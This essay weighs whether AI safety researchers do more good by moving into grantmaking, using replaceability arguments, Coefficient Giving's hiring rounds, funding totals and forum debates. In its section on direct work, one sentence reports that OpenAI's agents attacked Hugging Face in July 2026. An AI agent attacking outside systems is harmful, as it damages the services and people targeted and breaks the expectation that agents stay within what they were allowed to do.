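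Mendel's best-known example shows how hard this subtraction can be. Jason Gross asked him for $10,000 of computing for an experiment. Mendel encouraged him to think bigger, and after several conversations he gave Gross and Rajashree Agrawal $1 million to attempt something ambitious in formal software verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that programs do what they should. Gross and Agrawal founded a company, Theorem, which got into the start-up programme Y Combinator and then raised money at one of the highest valuations in its cohort. The founders say they would have been very unlikely to aim so high without the grant.

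This is good evidence that Mendel changed what happened. To find the value of the change, one would have to subtract the value of what Gross and Agrawal would otherwise have done, perhaps including the original experiment, and of what Coefficient would otherwise have done with the $1 million. One would also need to know how much Theorem's work reduces the risks from AI, which a high valuation doesn't measure.

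The amount to subtract varies a lot between grants. It may be small if the founder leaves a corporate job unrelated to safety, but it could cancel most of the gain if she leaves one of the best safety research teams. Stein-Perlman's figure of ten times the bar already takes the founder's alternatives into account, but a grantmaker who judges only the proposal will leave them out.

In a comment on Mendel's post, a colleague of his at Coefficient says that Mendel "obviously had way more impact" on two research areas than he would have had through direct work. The colleague points to dozens of projects by capable researchers, many of whom wouldn't otherwise have worked on AI safety. If so, the work those researchers gave up was probably of little value to AI safety, which is a better argument for Mendel's impact than the number of projects. But the colleague doesn't estimate the value of the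 research Mendel would have done himself, which the comparison also requires.

### What is a researcher's year worth?

Some estimates of an AI safety researcher's value are really costs. *Quant model for AI safety donations* lists figures for converting between researchers and dollars. 80,000 Hours implicitly used about $100,000 per worker per year, and the Oxford Prioritisation Project used $1.8 million for the whole career of a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit. These figures are convenient for comparing problems of very different sizes, but they can't help with the career question, because treating a researcher's cost as her value sets r at 1, and r is what someone choosing a career needs to find out.

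*Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* reports how a blogger's readers with experience in AI alignment valued different goods, compared with one extra technical researcher graduating from a programme like MATS. The blogger kept 50 of the 61 responses. The median respondent thought that a good grantmaker would need $125,000 to do as much good as one such researcher. On that view, $1 million given out by a good grantmaker is worth eight new researchers.

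A grantmaker who adds $600,000 in value would be worth about five researchers at $125,000 each. Dividing a $30 million budget by $125,000 gives 240 researchers, but this again credits the grantmaker with the whole budget. Respondents were valuing the creation of a new researcher, who would still need a salary, so even the figure of five isn't a comparison with a year of someone's research. One commenter wasn't sure whether "creating" a researcher covered all the training that made them a good candidate or only the last step.

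The author warned that the median came from a very wide range of answers and should be used only as a rough starting point. Some of the other prices look odd. Respondents valued an improvement in US AI policy from the 50th to the 55th percentile of possible outcomes at about $8.1 million, which one commenter found implausibly low for a government with a $6 trillion budget. Another thought that even very sharp researchers who fit the survey's description could differ in impact by a factor of 10,000 or more. If that is even roughly right, a particular person can learn little from the value of a typical researcher, and some people could easily reach an r of 12 while many others could not.

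Employers have given much higher figures. In 2018, 80,000 Hours asked organisations connected with effective altruism how much money they would need to make up for losing a typical recent hire for three years. Many said hundreds of thousands of dollars, and some said millions. 80,000 Hours later advised people not to rely on these numbers when choosing a career. Most respondents had probably thought about their answers for only a couple of minutes, and they had reasons to rate their own hires highly. Keeping an employee also saves the cost of finding a replacement, and that saving isn't part of a new applicant's value.

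Another of its explanations matters for AI safety now. An organisation that can easily raise money gains little from extra dollars, so it will ask for a lot of them to give up a good employee. The amount then mostly reflects how plentiful money is. The same thing can happen to a whole field. If donations grow faster than good projects, funders will lower the bar, and a dollar at the bar will do less good. A researcher whose work hasn't changed will then have a higher r. A grantmaker who improves $30 million of grants near the bar by 10% still adds $3 million at the bar, but that $3 million does less good than before. So more money doesn't always strengthen the case for grantmaking, but it does if the extra money would otherwise sit idle or if grantmakers can find projects well above the new bar.

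Another approach starts with the risk of catastrophe and estimates one researcher's share in reducing it. *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* does this with two sets of assumptions. In the low case, 10,000 researchers working for 20 years have a 1% chance of cutting the risk of extinction by 1%. In the middle case, 2,500 researchers working for five years have a 50% chance of cutting it by 5%. A year of one person's work saves about one life in the low case, slightly less than a £3,000 donation to an effective global health charity would achieve. In the middle case, a year's work is worth £62.5 million in such donations.

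The results differ by a factor of about 25,000. A factor of 250 comes from guesses about how much the research reduces the risk, which nobody has measured. The author spent only a couple of hours on the estimates.

Both cases also divide the whole field's achievement by the number of researchers, which gives the average value of a researcher, not the value of one more. *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* (Taylor, 2022) originally did the same. A commenter objected that a field of 500 people probably has much more than half the chance of success of a field of 1,000. He suggested assuming that each doubling of total research effort reduces the risk by a fixed percentage, perhaps 5–10%. On this assumption, an extra year of work adds about a tenth as much when the field has already done 10,000 years of work as when it has done 1,000. Taylor accepted the point and added a correction.

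Taylor compared safety work with an ordinary academic career and concluded that safety work looks extremely valuable unless someone holds quite a specific combination of pessimistic beliefs. Another commenter pointed out that this result shouldn't settle the choice between alignment research and other options such as grantmaking. Taylor agreed and had "no idea" which was more valuable.

These estimates can't settle the choice, because most of what drives them affects both careers. The value of a grant rises and falls with the value of the research it pays for, so if AI safety research is worth £62.5 million per person per year, grants for it are enormously valuable too. The choice depends instead on how one person's research compares with the work a funder would only just pay for, and on how much that person would improve the funder's choices. Taylor argues that someone who knows nothing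 about their own ability should assume they are a random draw from the field, so their expected contribution is the average, which a few outstanding researchers pull well above the median. After a few years of research, they will have a better idea of their own r, but someone who has never made a grant will still know very little about how far they could raise m1 above m0.

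## Would someone else have taken the job or funded the same projects?

How much good a new grantmaker does depends on who would have chosen the grants otherwise. *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (MacAskill, 2013) illustrates the general problem with Sophie, a graduate who can either work as a doctor for a charity in a poor country or take a lucrative job and give away two-thirds of her pay. As a doctor she would save ten lives a week. But charity jobs are competitive, so if she turned this one down, someone slightly less efficient would take it and might save nine. Taking the job would then save only one additional life a week.

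Sophie is much harder to replace as a donor than as a doctor, because whoever took the lucrative job in her place would probably give away very little. A grantmaker also decides where a lot of money goes, but the money is someone else's and will still be there if she turns down the job, so she is replaceable in the same way as Sophie the doctor.

The figure of nine lives is only an illustration. Later in the paper, MacAskill guesses, conservatively for his argument, that half the benefit of a charity job would happen anyway. That would make Sophie, the doctor, responsible for five lives a week. The size of the discount is therefore very uncertain, even in the original paper.

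### The chain of moves

Comparing Sophie with her replacement leaves out what the replacement would have done otherwise. Todd (2012) calls this comparison the "Simple Analysis" in *Which ethical careers make a difference?* and criticises it because filling one job sets off a chain of replacements in others. MacAskill says in a footnote that the full picture can be considerably more complicated than his example.

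Suppose Ana, a safety researcher, is offered a grantmaking job. If she declines, Ben will get it. If she accepts, Ben will run a fellowship that Carla would otherwise have run, and Dev will enter the field to take Ana's research post. The table gives invented values, in millions of dollars, for a year of each person's work.

| Person | If Ana becomes the grantmaker | If Ana stays in research |
|---|---|---|
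| Ana | Grantmaking, 3.0 | Research, 1.5 |
| Ben | Fellowship, 1.0 | Grantmaking, 2.4 |
| Carla | Job outside AI safety, 0 | Fellowship, 0.7 |
| Dev | Research, 1.1 | Job outside AI safety, 0 |
| Total | 5.1 | 4.6 |

Over the whole chain, Ana's move is worth $0.5 million. It looks like a mistake if she compares herself only with Ben, because she adds $0.6 million as a grantmaker and gives up $1.5 million of research. If there were no Ben and the grantmaking job would have stayed empty, the move would be worth $2.6 million.

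Nobody can trace precisely the chain of job changes that follows when one person takes a post. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan (2014), in *What does economics tell us about replaceability?*, argues that the extent to which a new worker displaces others varies a lot between industries, partly depending on how strongly the supply of workers and the demand for them respond to pay. One more good applicant displaces someone else if the employer has a fixed number of posts and plenty of suitable applicants, but adds a worker if the employer would hire everyone who is good enough.

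80,000 Hours did a lot to popularise the replaceability argument, but in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), it apologised for having sometimes suggested that a person's direct impact in a job is typically close to zero. The argument only shows that people make less difference than they appear to, and half of a very large impact is still large. The employer may fail to find anyone else at the same salary, the top candidate may be much better than the next, and the person displaced can do something useful elsewhere. The organisation worried that it had put some people off jobs at high-impact organisations, including 80,000 Hours itself.

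It advised people either to ask the employer what would happen if they turned down the job, or to give more weight to things they can judge more easily, such as their fit for the job. Several Coefficient staff have answered that question publicly.

### Can a job have hundreds of applicants and no replacement?

When Coefficient offered Jake Mendel his job in 2024, it told him that it had no other candidate left to make an offer to if he declined. He describes this in another version of his recruitment post, *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* (2025). His team then wanted to hire three or four more people and wasn't sure it would find them. Luke Muehlhauser wrote in his own 2026 recruitment post that when a strong candidate turns Coefficient down, it often just ends up with one fewer grantmaker. His teams routinely closed hiring rounds with fewer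 hires than planned, and they had extended the deadline for the round he was advertising because too few people had applied.

Both men were recruiting, so they had a reason to tell candidates they would be irreplaceable. But Coefficient staff have been saying this for years, sometimes in answer to sceptical questions. In *AMA*, a public question session (Cotra, Hazell and colleagues, 2023), one questioner expected so many applicants with similar values that the best of them would be about equally good. Eli Rose, who had helped with hiring for one of the teams, disagreed. In the rounds he had seen, it often looked as if the team would have hired nobody without the top one to three candidates, and some rounds did end with no hires. Muehlhauser thought the same of roughly four rounds he had run.

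A real vacancy is better evidence than a guess about what would have happened. Muehlhauser said in the same session that the two people who first led Coefficient's grantmaking on technical alignment had left for more direct work. It had been hard to find technical people who wanted to make grants, and Ajeya Cotra eventually moved from research to grantmaking.

Coefficient's 2018 hiring round for research analysts seems to suggest the opposite. 80,000 Hours cites its hundreds of applicants, 12 in-person trials and five offers to show how hard it is to get in. Muehlhauser writes in *Reflections on Our 2018 Generalist Research Analyst Recruiting* that over a hundred applicants had very strong résumés and seemed to share the organisation's aims. Coefficient hired four people after the trials, and a fifth without a trial because of outstanding work tests.

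Candidates can use an acceptance rate to estimate their chance of an offer, but they can learn very little from it about what happens if they refuse. Suppose 300 people apply for four posts. If only three meet the funder's standard, the funder makes three offers, and every refusal leaves another post empty. If ten meet the standard, the funder makes four offers, and if someone refuses, it offers the post to the fifth-best candidate. About 1% of applicants get an offer in both cases.

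Even when good replacements exist, the employer may be unable to identify them or put them to work. In the 2018 round, which was for research jobs rather than grantmaking jobs, Muehlhauser's team couldn't tell whether most candidates would fit until about two months into a three-month trial. Much of the work was new, so the team had few training materials and no finished examples to show people. Muehlhauser suspected that several of those he turned away could excel at the organisation later.

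Possible replacements may also never apply. Three of the five people hired in 2018 might well not have applied without personal encouragement. Mendel says his team needs people who could succeed as researchers, and that most of them don't want to leave research. A commenter on his post had approached about ten people he would like to see making grants. Many weren't willing to leave their current roles but were interested in recommending grants while keeping them. More people may therefore be available to replace a grantmaker's judgement than to do the job full-time.

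### What if the funder lowered its hiring bar?

A funder short of staff could hire the next person on its list. Mendel expected the bar to be slightly lower in the 2025 round, but he thought lowering it a lot would do diffuse long-term damage. He acknowledged that his team might have the balance wrong. In the 2023 session, Rose tentatively guessed that the bar had been somewhat too high.

Suppose a funder's best candidate for a post would add $3 million of value a year, and the runner-up would add $2 million but falls below the funder's hiring bar. If the funder would rather leave the post empty than hire the runner-up, the best candidate adds the full $3 million by accepting. If the funder would lower its bar, she adds only $1 million. So $2 million of her apparent impact comes from the funder's refusal to make a useful hire.

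The funder may be right to refuse the second candidate, since a weak grantmaker can fund harmful projects or take up more of a manager's time than the grants are worth. The person with the offer doesn't need to know whether the funder is right, because her impact depends on what the funder will actually do. But the question matters a great deal for the field. If the hiring bar is too high, lowering it would bring in more grantmakers without taking anyone out of research who didn't already want to leave.

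Seniority matters too. Muehlhauser told a commenter that generalist jobs often suit people straight out of university, but that his team can hire only so many of them before it needs more experienced managers. A junior candidate may therefore be competing for a limited number of places, while a senior candidate who can manage people makes room for more hires.

Funders usually advertise an unfilled job again, so a funder whose offer is refused may lose a year of someone's work rather than a whole career. Mendel's experience is also getting old, because the technical team had three grant investigators when he wrote his post and Coefficient's AI teams have grown a lot since. Candidates can ask about the current situation. Mendel said applicants could tell the team they would drop out if it found enough other good people, and he promised to let them know if it did.

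If nobody could replace someone as a grantmaker, she may be just as hard to replace in her current job. Kim notes that people with good judgement about what the field needs are likely to be in important roles already. If Ana's research post would also stay empty if she left, she should subtract the full value of her research from the value of her grantmaking.

### Would the project have happened anyway?

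Even if nobody else had taken a grantmaker's job, some of the same projects would have gone ahead. Colleagues would have picked up part of the work, other funders would have paid for some of the projects, and some founders would have started without the grant.

A colleague of Mendel's thought that without Mendel, Coefficient would still have made grants in theory and in interpretability (the study of what goes on inside AI models), but fewer of them, and they would have done less good. The colleague knew these areas less well, so he expected that he would have written a worse call for proposals, evaluated applications more slowly and found it harder to defend unusual grants to others. This comparison is more useful than assuming nobody would have done the work, because some of the value would have remained without Mendel.

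Mendel argues that his colleagues couldn't have absorbed most of the work, because the technical team tripled in size in a year and roughly tripled its grants, and the team believes the good done per dollar didn't fall. This fits his claim that staff were the constraint. But in that same year, 2025, Coefficient also put out a large call for safety research, and interest in the field was growing, so a smaller team would probably still have given out some of the extra money.

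Another funder could easily have paid for the $10,000 of computing that Jason Gross originally requested. But nobody had proposed the $1 million project that became Theorem, so nobody else could have approved it. A different person in Mendel's job might have approved only the $10,000.

Someone else might have started a similar company later, since investors were evidently willing to pay for this sort of work, although Mendel says Theorem was the first company of its kind to get into Y Combinator. Mendel is also the source for the founders' view that they would have aimed lower without the grant, and chose the example to attract applicants.

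The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) had already considered a fellowship when Julian Hazell suggested one, so he deserves credit only for making it more likely or bringing it forward. If there was a 40% chance that the institute would have gone ahead anyway, he added 60% of what the fellowship achieved beyond the next-best use of the money and the staff's time. Nobody knows the true percentage. The institute's staff are better placed to estimate it than Hazell, but they have a reason to be generous to a funder.

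Catherine Brewer thinks that if Coefficient had moved more slowly, it would probably have lost the two researchers who were leaving an AI laboratory. This is plausible, because the researchers had other offers, and people in that position can't wait long for a grant. But the value of the work they gave up by turning down those offers has to be subtracted from the benefit of the grant. If that work was at another safety organisation, it could cancel much of the benefit.

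The offers also show that speed mattered more here than any special insight of Brewer's. Another competent grantmaker with a free week might have made the same grant, which is a reason to have more grantmakers. The Theorem case depends much more on who the grantmaker was.

The people telling these stories either made the grants or work for the funder that did, and they naturally remember the grants that seemed to matter. Projects that Coefficient turned down or reached too late would be better evidence. If most of them got funding elsewhere within a few months, grantmakers are easier to replace than the stories suggest. If most were abandoned, the stories may be typical.

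### Proposals that other funders refused

A grantmaker can make a difference by funding good projects that nobody else will, but this strategy runs into adverse selection, because the proposals still looking for money include many that other funders had good reason to refuse. 80,000 Hours calls this "a real problem" and says that part of the job is working out whether other funders refused a proposal and, if so, whether they were right.

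A new grantmaker may add little if a funder's existing staff already pick most of the good projects. Suppose the funder receives 100 proposals of equal size. Twenty are worth three times the funding bar per dollar and 80 are worth half of it. The staff accept 80% of the good ones and 20% of the poor ones, so they fund 16 of each, and their grants average 1.75 times the bar. That leaves four good proposals and 64 poor ones. A second grantmaker with equally good judgement would accept about three of the good ones and 13 of the poor ones. Her grants would average exactly the bar, so she would have done just as well by funding ordinary projects at the bar.

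The example assumes the two make their mistakes independently. If they have similar backgrounds and ask the same experts for references, the second will tend to reject the same good proposals as the first, and her grants will be worse still. She does better if she knows something the first funder's staff didn't, such as whether a proposal in information security is technically sound.

The calculation changes if funders turn projects down for lack of time. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, writes that he regularly saw proposals plausibly above Coefficient's bar get rejected or delayed, mostly because staff didn't have time to evaluate them. If the first funder had time to read only a random half of the 100 proposals, the unread half would still contain about ten good ones. The second grantmaker's choices from these would average 1.75 times the bar, the same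 as the first funder's.

Outsiders can't easily tell which kind of refusal has occurred. Muehlhauser has said that a good organisation may be short of money because it wants to depend less on Coefficient, because it found new uses for money soon after its last grant, or because it is still in the queue. He also said that private information made him less keen on some groups that the Survival and Flourishing Fund had supported. A grantmaker at a smaller fund sees only that the group needs money. One commenter suggested that Coefficient tell the other fund which explanation applied to each group.

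Active grantmaking avoids part of this problem, since nobody has refused a project that doesn't exist yet. But a gap that has stayed open for years may also be a warning, if capable founders looked at it and decided that the project wouldn't work.

### Is direct work any harder to replace?

The same discount applies to research jobs. Hazell quotes an admission rate of 4–7% for MATS, the research training programme. As with Coefficient's hiring, this rate doesn't show what would have happened without a particular fellow. But places are limited, and if the programme turned away good applicants, the next on the list would probably have done nearly as well. Rose also expected Coefficient's technical jobs to attract many fewer applicants than safety research jobs at AI companies, partly because the companies pay more.

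Experienced researchers are probably harder to replace. In the 2023 session, Cotra said that AI safety could use more strong researchers at every level, but that people who can mentor junior researchers were in shorter supply. A researcher who can supervise five others can make room for more hires, as a senior grantmaker can.

Even when a researcher would be hard to replace, another team might reach the same results. If that team would have published a finding three months later, her work brought it forward by three months. She can make this less likely by choosing questions that few others are working on.

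A more specific argument applies to safety work that AI companies find useful. A company has commercial reasons to stop its models from causing harm, because harm damages its brand and invites lawsuits and regulation. In a simple model, it keeps spending on safety until another dollar there brings in no more profit than another dollar spent on making its models more capable. It would pay to train its models not to take harmful actions anyway, so a person who does this work adds roughly nothing. If a nonprofit does the work instead, the company saves money it can spend on building more powerful models. Companies have had stronger commercial reasons to invest in safety since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, so the argument now covers more kinds of work.

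The conclusion that such work adds roughly nothing repeats the strong version of replaceability and has the same weakness. The model assumes that companies understand the risks well enough to spend the profitable amount, and that they can turn money into good safety research whenever they want. Good researchers are scarce, so a company that loses one may have to wait or settle for someone worse. It may also discover that the work was worth paying for only after something has gone wrong. Someone who cares about preventing a catastrophe may do the job differently from someone who only needs an AI model to pass the company's tests. Companies also have much less reason to pay for some kinds of safety work, such as advocating stricter laws or developing ways to verify an international treaty on AI.

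This argument can't favour grantmaking in general, because it applies equally to grants. A grantmaker who pays for research that an AI company would have produced a few months later has achieved little, even if they would have been hard to replace.

Unlike most researchers, a grantmaker who leaves a promising line of research may be able to fund someone else to continue it, if her employer's conflict-of-interest rules allow it. The field loses little from her move only if someone else can do the research nearly as well as she could.

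## Does AI safety need more grantmakers more than it needs more people doing the work?

In May 2026, Muehlhauser claimed that a new hire at Coefficient would probably move over $30 million in the first year, and that without the hire those grants would usually be delayed. Commenters on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* raised many objections to this claim. Muehlhauser expected Good Ventures, Coefficient's main funding partner, to provide about $1 billion for AI grants that year. He added that dozens of other philanthropists hoped to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over several years, and that most of that money depended on a tiny number of advisers.

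If he is right, one more grantmaker gets dozens or hundreds of people working a year earlier, and few researchers could match that. But money can also go unspent because the field lacks people who can run good projects. In that case, a new grantmaker will find little worth funding and might do more good by running a project herself.

### What happened when one team tripled

The only rough test comes from Coefficient's technical AI safety team. Mendel reports in *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* that the team tripled in a year and had three grant investigators by late 2025. It made $40 million in grants in 2024 and expected to make over $140 million in 2025. The team thought its grants still did about as much good per dollar, both the best ones and those near the funding bar.

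If the team went from one investigator to three, the two new ones came with an extra $100 million, or $50 million each. This fits Muehlhauser's estimate. It also counts against the idea that good projects were running out, since in that case the second and third investigators should have found worse grants than the first.

But the budget grew at the same time. A foundation that decides to spend more will usually hire people to do it, so staff and grants can rise together even if staff were never the limit. The large call for proposals and growing interest in the field probably also raised the total. And the team didn't do all the work itself, because Mendel often left the non-technical side of large grants to a generalist from outside it. A year in which only the team or only the budget grew would be much more informative.

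August 2026 comes fairly close to the second case. Coefficient committed about as much that month as in all of 2025, and its staff had certainly not grown twelvefold. Staff had probably worked on some of these grants for months, and grants had become larger. Even so, the amount of money one grantmaker can direct isn't fixed. A funder willing to make larger grants can spend more without hiring anyone, though it may fund worse projects.

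The team's judgement about quality is weaker evidence than the dollar figures, because the team was assessing its own grants in a recruitment post and the latest were less than a year old. Still, a colleague of his explains how that judgement could be right. A new grantmaker often takes charge of an area that nobody else had time for, and finds excellent projects there as well as mediocre ones. The colleague thinks the team is probably neglecting other areas as valuable as interpretability.

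### Why do well-known organisations still need money?

Scott Alexander, a blogger who has sometimes evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, was the commenter who named five organisations that could each absorb another $10 million: the research groups Palisade, Apollo and METR, the training programme MATS, and Tarbell, which supports journalism about AI. He found it hard to reconcile this with a shortage of grantmakers, because if millions of dollars are unspent, it seems odd not to give them to these organisations.

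Julia Wise, another commenter, pointed out that Coefficient had already funded almost all of the five, most of them within the past year. A larger staff would address only two of the reasons Muehlhauser gave for such gaps: some organisations are waiting in Coefficient's queue, and some have found new uses for money soon after their last grant. More staff wouldn't help an organisation that wants other funders, or one whose extra spending would fall below the funding bar. Muehlhauser didn't say how common each reason is, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gap more grantmakers would close.

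Alexander also asked about the fund's temporary evaluators, people without long careers in AI safety who in a month or two move millions of dollars to organisations like the five he named. He argued that if this works, it must be easy enough for Coefficient to do too, and if it doesn't, the fund is doing harm and should stop.

The figures support his view. Twelve recommenders directed about $63 million in the fund's main round of 2026, a little over $5 million each. If each spent two months on the round, that is a rate of more than $30 million a year per person, about what Muehlhauser expects from a new full-time hire.

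Muehlhauser replied that, as far as he knew, the fund did almost nothing except respond to applications. He expected his own team to spend most of the staff time it gained from the hiring round on strategy for particular areas, such as information security, and on designing new projects and finding founders for them. He also wondered whether grantmakers with more time would have made the same choices as the fund's evaluators.

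This answer is reasonable, but it narrows the original claim. If grantmakers are mainly needed to create new grantees, the shortage of them doesn't explain why existing organisations go without money. The $30 million figure also becomes harder to interpret, because by Muehlhauser's own account creating a grantee takes far more staff time per dollar than answering an application. Someone who moves $30 million in a year probably handles many renewals and large proposals, work that temporary evaluators seem able to do.

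Funders might therefore get more evaluation done without taking many people out of direct work. A researcher who reviews proposals for six weeks a year still has most of the year for research. Peter Slattery, who had discussed the problem with Coefficient grantmakers, suggested starting people with very small grants or part-time work and giving larger budgets to those who do well. Another commenter noted that funders in other fields rely on part-time outside reviewers, although independent experts may be harder to find in AI safety.

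Many people want to be grantmakers. Coefficient received over 1,500 applications for its May 2026 round, according to what appears to be its rejection email, posted by a rejected applicant. Several commenters concluded that there was no real shortage of grantmakers, but there is one if few applicants met Coefficient's standard. In that case, a general appeal for more grantmakers will mostly lead to more rejections.

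### How many workers does each grantmaker support?

Marcus Abramovitch, also commenting on Muehlhauser's post, tried to check the shortage by estimating the ratio of workers to grantmakers. He extrapolated earlier estimates of the field's size to get about 1,400 full-time equivalents working on AI safety in 2026. He assumed 50 full-time grantmakers, based on Hazell's range, though he suspected the true number was somewhat higher. This gives 28 workers per grantmaker. If an average organisation has about ten staff, a figure he got from Anthropic's AI model Claude, each grantmaker has roughly three organisations to look after.

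Abramovitch thought a grantmaker should manage many more than three, especially since renewals for established groups such as MATS and Redwood should need little review. Also, many of the 1,400 work for AI companies or governments and don't need grants. He suspected grantmakers were more talented than the average person they fund, in which case having too many of them would take talented people away from direct work.

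A Coefficient grantmaker who posts as "cb", speaking personally, thought 1,400 was too low because the estimates miss people at AI companies and universities. But cb mainly objected that Abramovitch had counted the wrong people. Grantmakers put a lot of effort into bringing new people into the field, so cb would compare the number of grantmakers with the number of people who could be working on AI safety if somebody paid them. Some renewals also take time because grantmakers use them to improve what an organisation does. One of cb's colleagues worked closely with Heron AI Security on a shortlist of pressing problems in information security, and Heron then started programmes to address them.

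Abramovitch agreed that recruiting people into the field takes longer, but he didn't find the rest convincing. He argued that if there were one grantmaker for every worker, everyone would agree that some grantmakers should do the work instead. And since many people think nearly anyone could contribute to AI safety with funding, cb's ratio would make grantmakers look scarce however many there were. cb had also written that Coefficient found it harder to evaluate or create opportunities than to direct money to them. Abramovitch thought this could just mean that money is plentiful and that grantmakers should move into direct work.

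His ratio is very sensitive to its inputs. It falls from 28 to 7 if there are 100 grantmakers, which is plausible after the hiring in 2026, and only half of the 1,400 workers depend on grants. Adding the people that cb thinks are missing would raise it again. Even an accurate ratio would be an average, but the career choice depends on what one more person would add as a grantmaker or in direct work.

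At $250,000 a year each, the illustrative figure used earlier for a researcher, the 1,400 existing workers cost $350 million a year. Coefficient alone was on track to commit over $1 billion to AI in 2026. Some of that money covers several years, and some projects cost far more per person, but funding is growing faster than the existing workforce can use it. If 50 grantmakers each moved $30 million a year, they could pay for 6,000 people. They could spend that much well only if many more people came to do the work, so the field needs either grantmakers who are good at recruiting or people who will come without being recruited.

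Headcounts also don't measure what grantmakers know. A commenter on *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* had criticised Coefficient and then had three calls with its staff. The commenter thought Coefficient could fund work on the hardest technical parts of alignment but mostly didn't, because few of its grantmakers understood them. They guessed that one grantmaker who did, and who could persuade colleagues, would roughly double the really well-directed money. If this is even partly true, ten more generalists might not make up for the lack of one such person. But anyone who fits that description is probably also a very good researcher, so hiring them as a grantmaker would be a serious loss to research.

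### Could grantmakers investigate less?

A funder short of staff can also spend less time on each grant. A commenter named Buhl had the impression that Coefficient's grantmakers spend a lot of time forming their own detailed views of each proposal, and asked why Coefficient should hire more people instead of being less rigorous.

Suppose a thorough grantmaker makes ten grants of $1 million a year, and they average twice the value of grants at the funding bar. Together they do as much good as $20 million spent at the bar, a gain of $10 million. If she spends half as long on each grant and makes twenty, the gain is the same if their average value falls to 1.5 times the bar, and larger if it falls by less. Less rigour could easily be worthwhile for small grants or familiar organisations. It is riskier when a project could backfire badly, since one very harmful grant can cancel the benefit of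 many good ones.

Hazell replied that, as far as he could tell, AI safety funders already investigate less rigorously than they did a year earlier, though he admitted that this didn't fully answer Buhl. Coefficient's lighter approval process fits his impression. Less rigorous investigation can save only a limited amount of time. Another commenter, Jay K, argued that legal risk and administrative costs rise roughly in line with the number of grants, regardless of size, so a funder that makes twice as many grants also needs more staff other than grantmakers.

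Buhl guessed that Coefficient would defend its hiring by pointing to active grantmaking, where cutting corners helps much less than it does in reviewing proposals. A grantmaker can decide on a written proposal in an afternoon if she has to, but when nobody has proposed a project, she still has to find someone to run it.

### Are founders scarcer than grantmakers?

Buhl also doubted that active grantmaking is the best use of a capable person. After some work helping new organisations start, Buhl came to think that people generally achieve more by starting one organisation themselves than by persuading others to start two. Conveying a vision to someone else is hard, and so is finding someone talented enough who isn't already doing something equally good.

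Muehlhauser accepts in a footnote that a lack of founders also limits how many new grantees his teams can create. But he thinks grantmakers can find more founders by spending more time searching. Much of his teams' success came from people outside their immediate networks, who went on to build large organisations that filled important gaps.

How much good a grantmaker does by recruiting founders depends heavily on what those founders would otherwise have done. Suppose someone could start an organisation that does $10 million of good, or could become a grantmaker and persuade three other people to start organisations that do $7 million of good each. If the three give up safety work worth $4 million each, the grantmaker adds $9 million, slightly less than the $10 million she would add as a founder. If they leave jobs where they were doing only $1 million of good each, she adds $18 million.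 These figures are invented and leave out the cost of the grants, which is higher for three organisations than for one. But if Muehlhauser's founders did come from outside the field, Buhl's rule of thumb may not apply to them.

Aaron Scher, who joined the thread in July 2026, wanted to know what would count as a shortage of grantmakers, given that nearly everyone thinks they need more capacity. He set out four possible situations:

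| | Little money | Plenty of money |
|---|---|---|
| **Many strong applicants** | Grantmakers matter because they have to set priorities, but the field may not need many of them | Existing staff can fund most applicants, though more staff could help to avoid harmful projects |
| **Few strong applicants** | Grantmakers should do direct work themselves, or perhaps raise money | Grantmakers could try to create new projects, or stop hiring and move into direct work |

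Scher thinks AI safety now has plenty of money and few strong applicants. If so, the case for hiring more grantmakers depends on whether active grantmaking works, and he expects it to be very hard because most attempts to build up a field are. He would want much more evidence before taking such a job. Jay K is less sure that strong applicants are scarce, but agrees that very little is clear about active grantmaking. Some funders, including Coefficient, do seem to have had some success with it.

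A comment by Peter Favaloro, who was setting up Open Philanthropy's new technical grantmaking team, partly supports Scher. He agreed that a lack of grantmakers had held back Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants over the previous year or two. But when staff tried to find out what they were missing, before publishing an open call for applications, they were somewhat surprised by how few excellent projects were ready to fund. Favaloro was planning to recruit more grantmakers, so he had no obvious reason to understate the backlog.

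The team's grants later more than tripled. If excellent projects were rare beforehand, either the new staff and the open call prompted new ones, the field grew by itself, or the team lowered its standards without noticing. The first explanation would be good evidence for active grantmaking, but the totals alone can't distinguish it from the others. Muehlhauser reports "strong success" in creating new grantees but doesn't say how many searches failed or how long each one took. A prospective grantmaker would learn much more from those figures than from the amount of money available.

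A shortage of founders also doesn't mean the field needs more of every kind of direct worker. A junior researcher who needs a job and a supervisor adds to the demand for people who can build organisations. Sophie Kim argued in the thread that because a few researchers produce most of the value, many of the others would achieve much more by directing tens of millions of dollars than by writing another paper. She was working on a project to train more grantmakers, but her argument is sound if those researchers would be good at grantmaking. It also gives the few who produce most of the value a reason to stay in research.

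### How much new money is coming?

Much of the urgency comes from money that donors haven't given yet. Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, pointed to the OpenAI Foundation, whose 26% stake in OpenAI was worth about $220 billion that May, and to Anthropic's seven co-founders, who have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. As Smith reports, she estimated that stock-market listings by the two companies would create about $370 billion in charitable assets. Her range for the resulting annual giving runs from $37 billion, if donors spend a tenth of those assets each year, to $100 billion, about a sixth of what all American donors give now. *Reflections on “third wave” philanthropy and a new generation of tech wealth* repeats this range but treats it as speculative. The range also covers giving to every cause, from malaria to universities.

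Berger's own rough figure is $40 billion a year, but he thought the total depended heavily on the value of two volatile companies and on how quickly donors would spend, especially in the early years. He set out these reservations in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, a July 2026 conversation with the Stanford political theorist Rob Reich. (Coefficient helps to fund the magazine.)

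Reich thought the estimate could be far too high, because even wealthy people have tended to give away only 1–1.5% a year. At that rate, $370 billion would produce about $4–6 billion a year. He worried that many donors would use donor-advised funds, which give them an immediate tax deduction but set no deadline for passing the money to charities. Berger believed that such funds pay out around 20% a year on average, but Reich answered that some donors still leave their money there for a lifetime. Reich also thought the estimate could be too low, because people who expect advanced AI to transform the world within ten or twenty years have a strong reason to give before it does.

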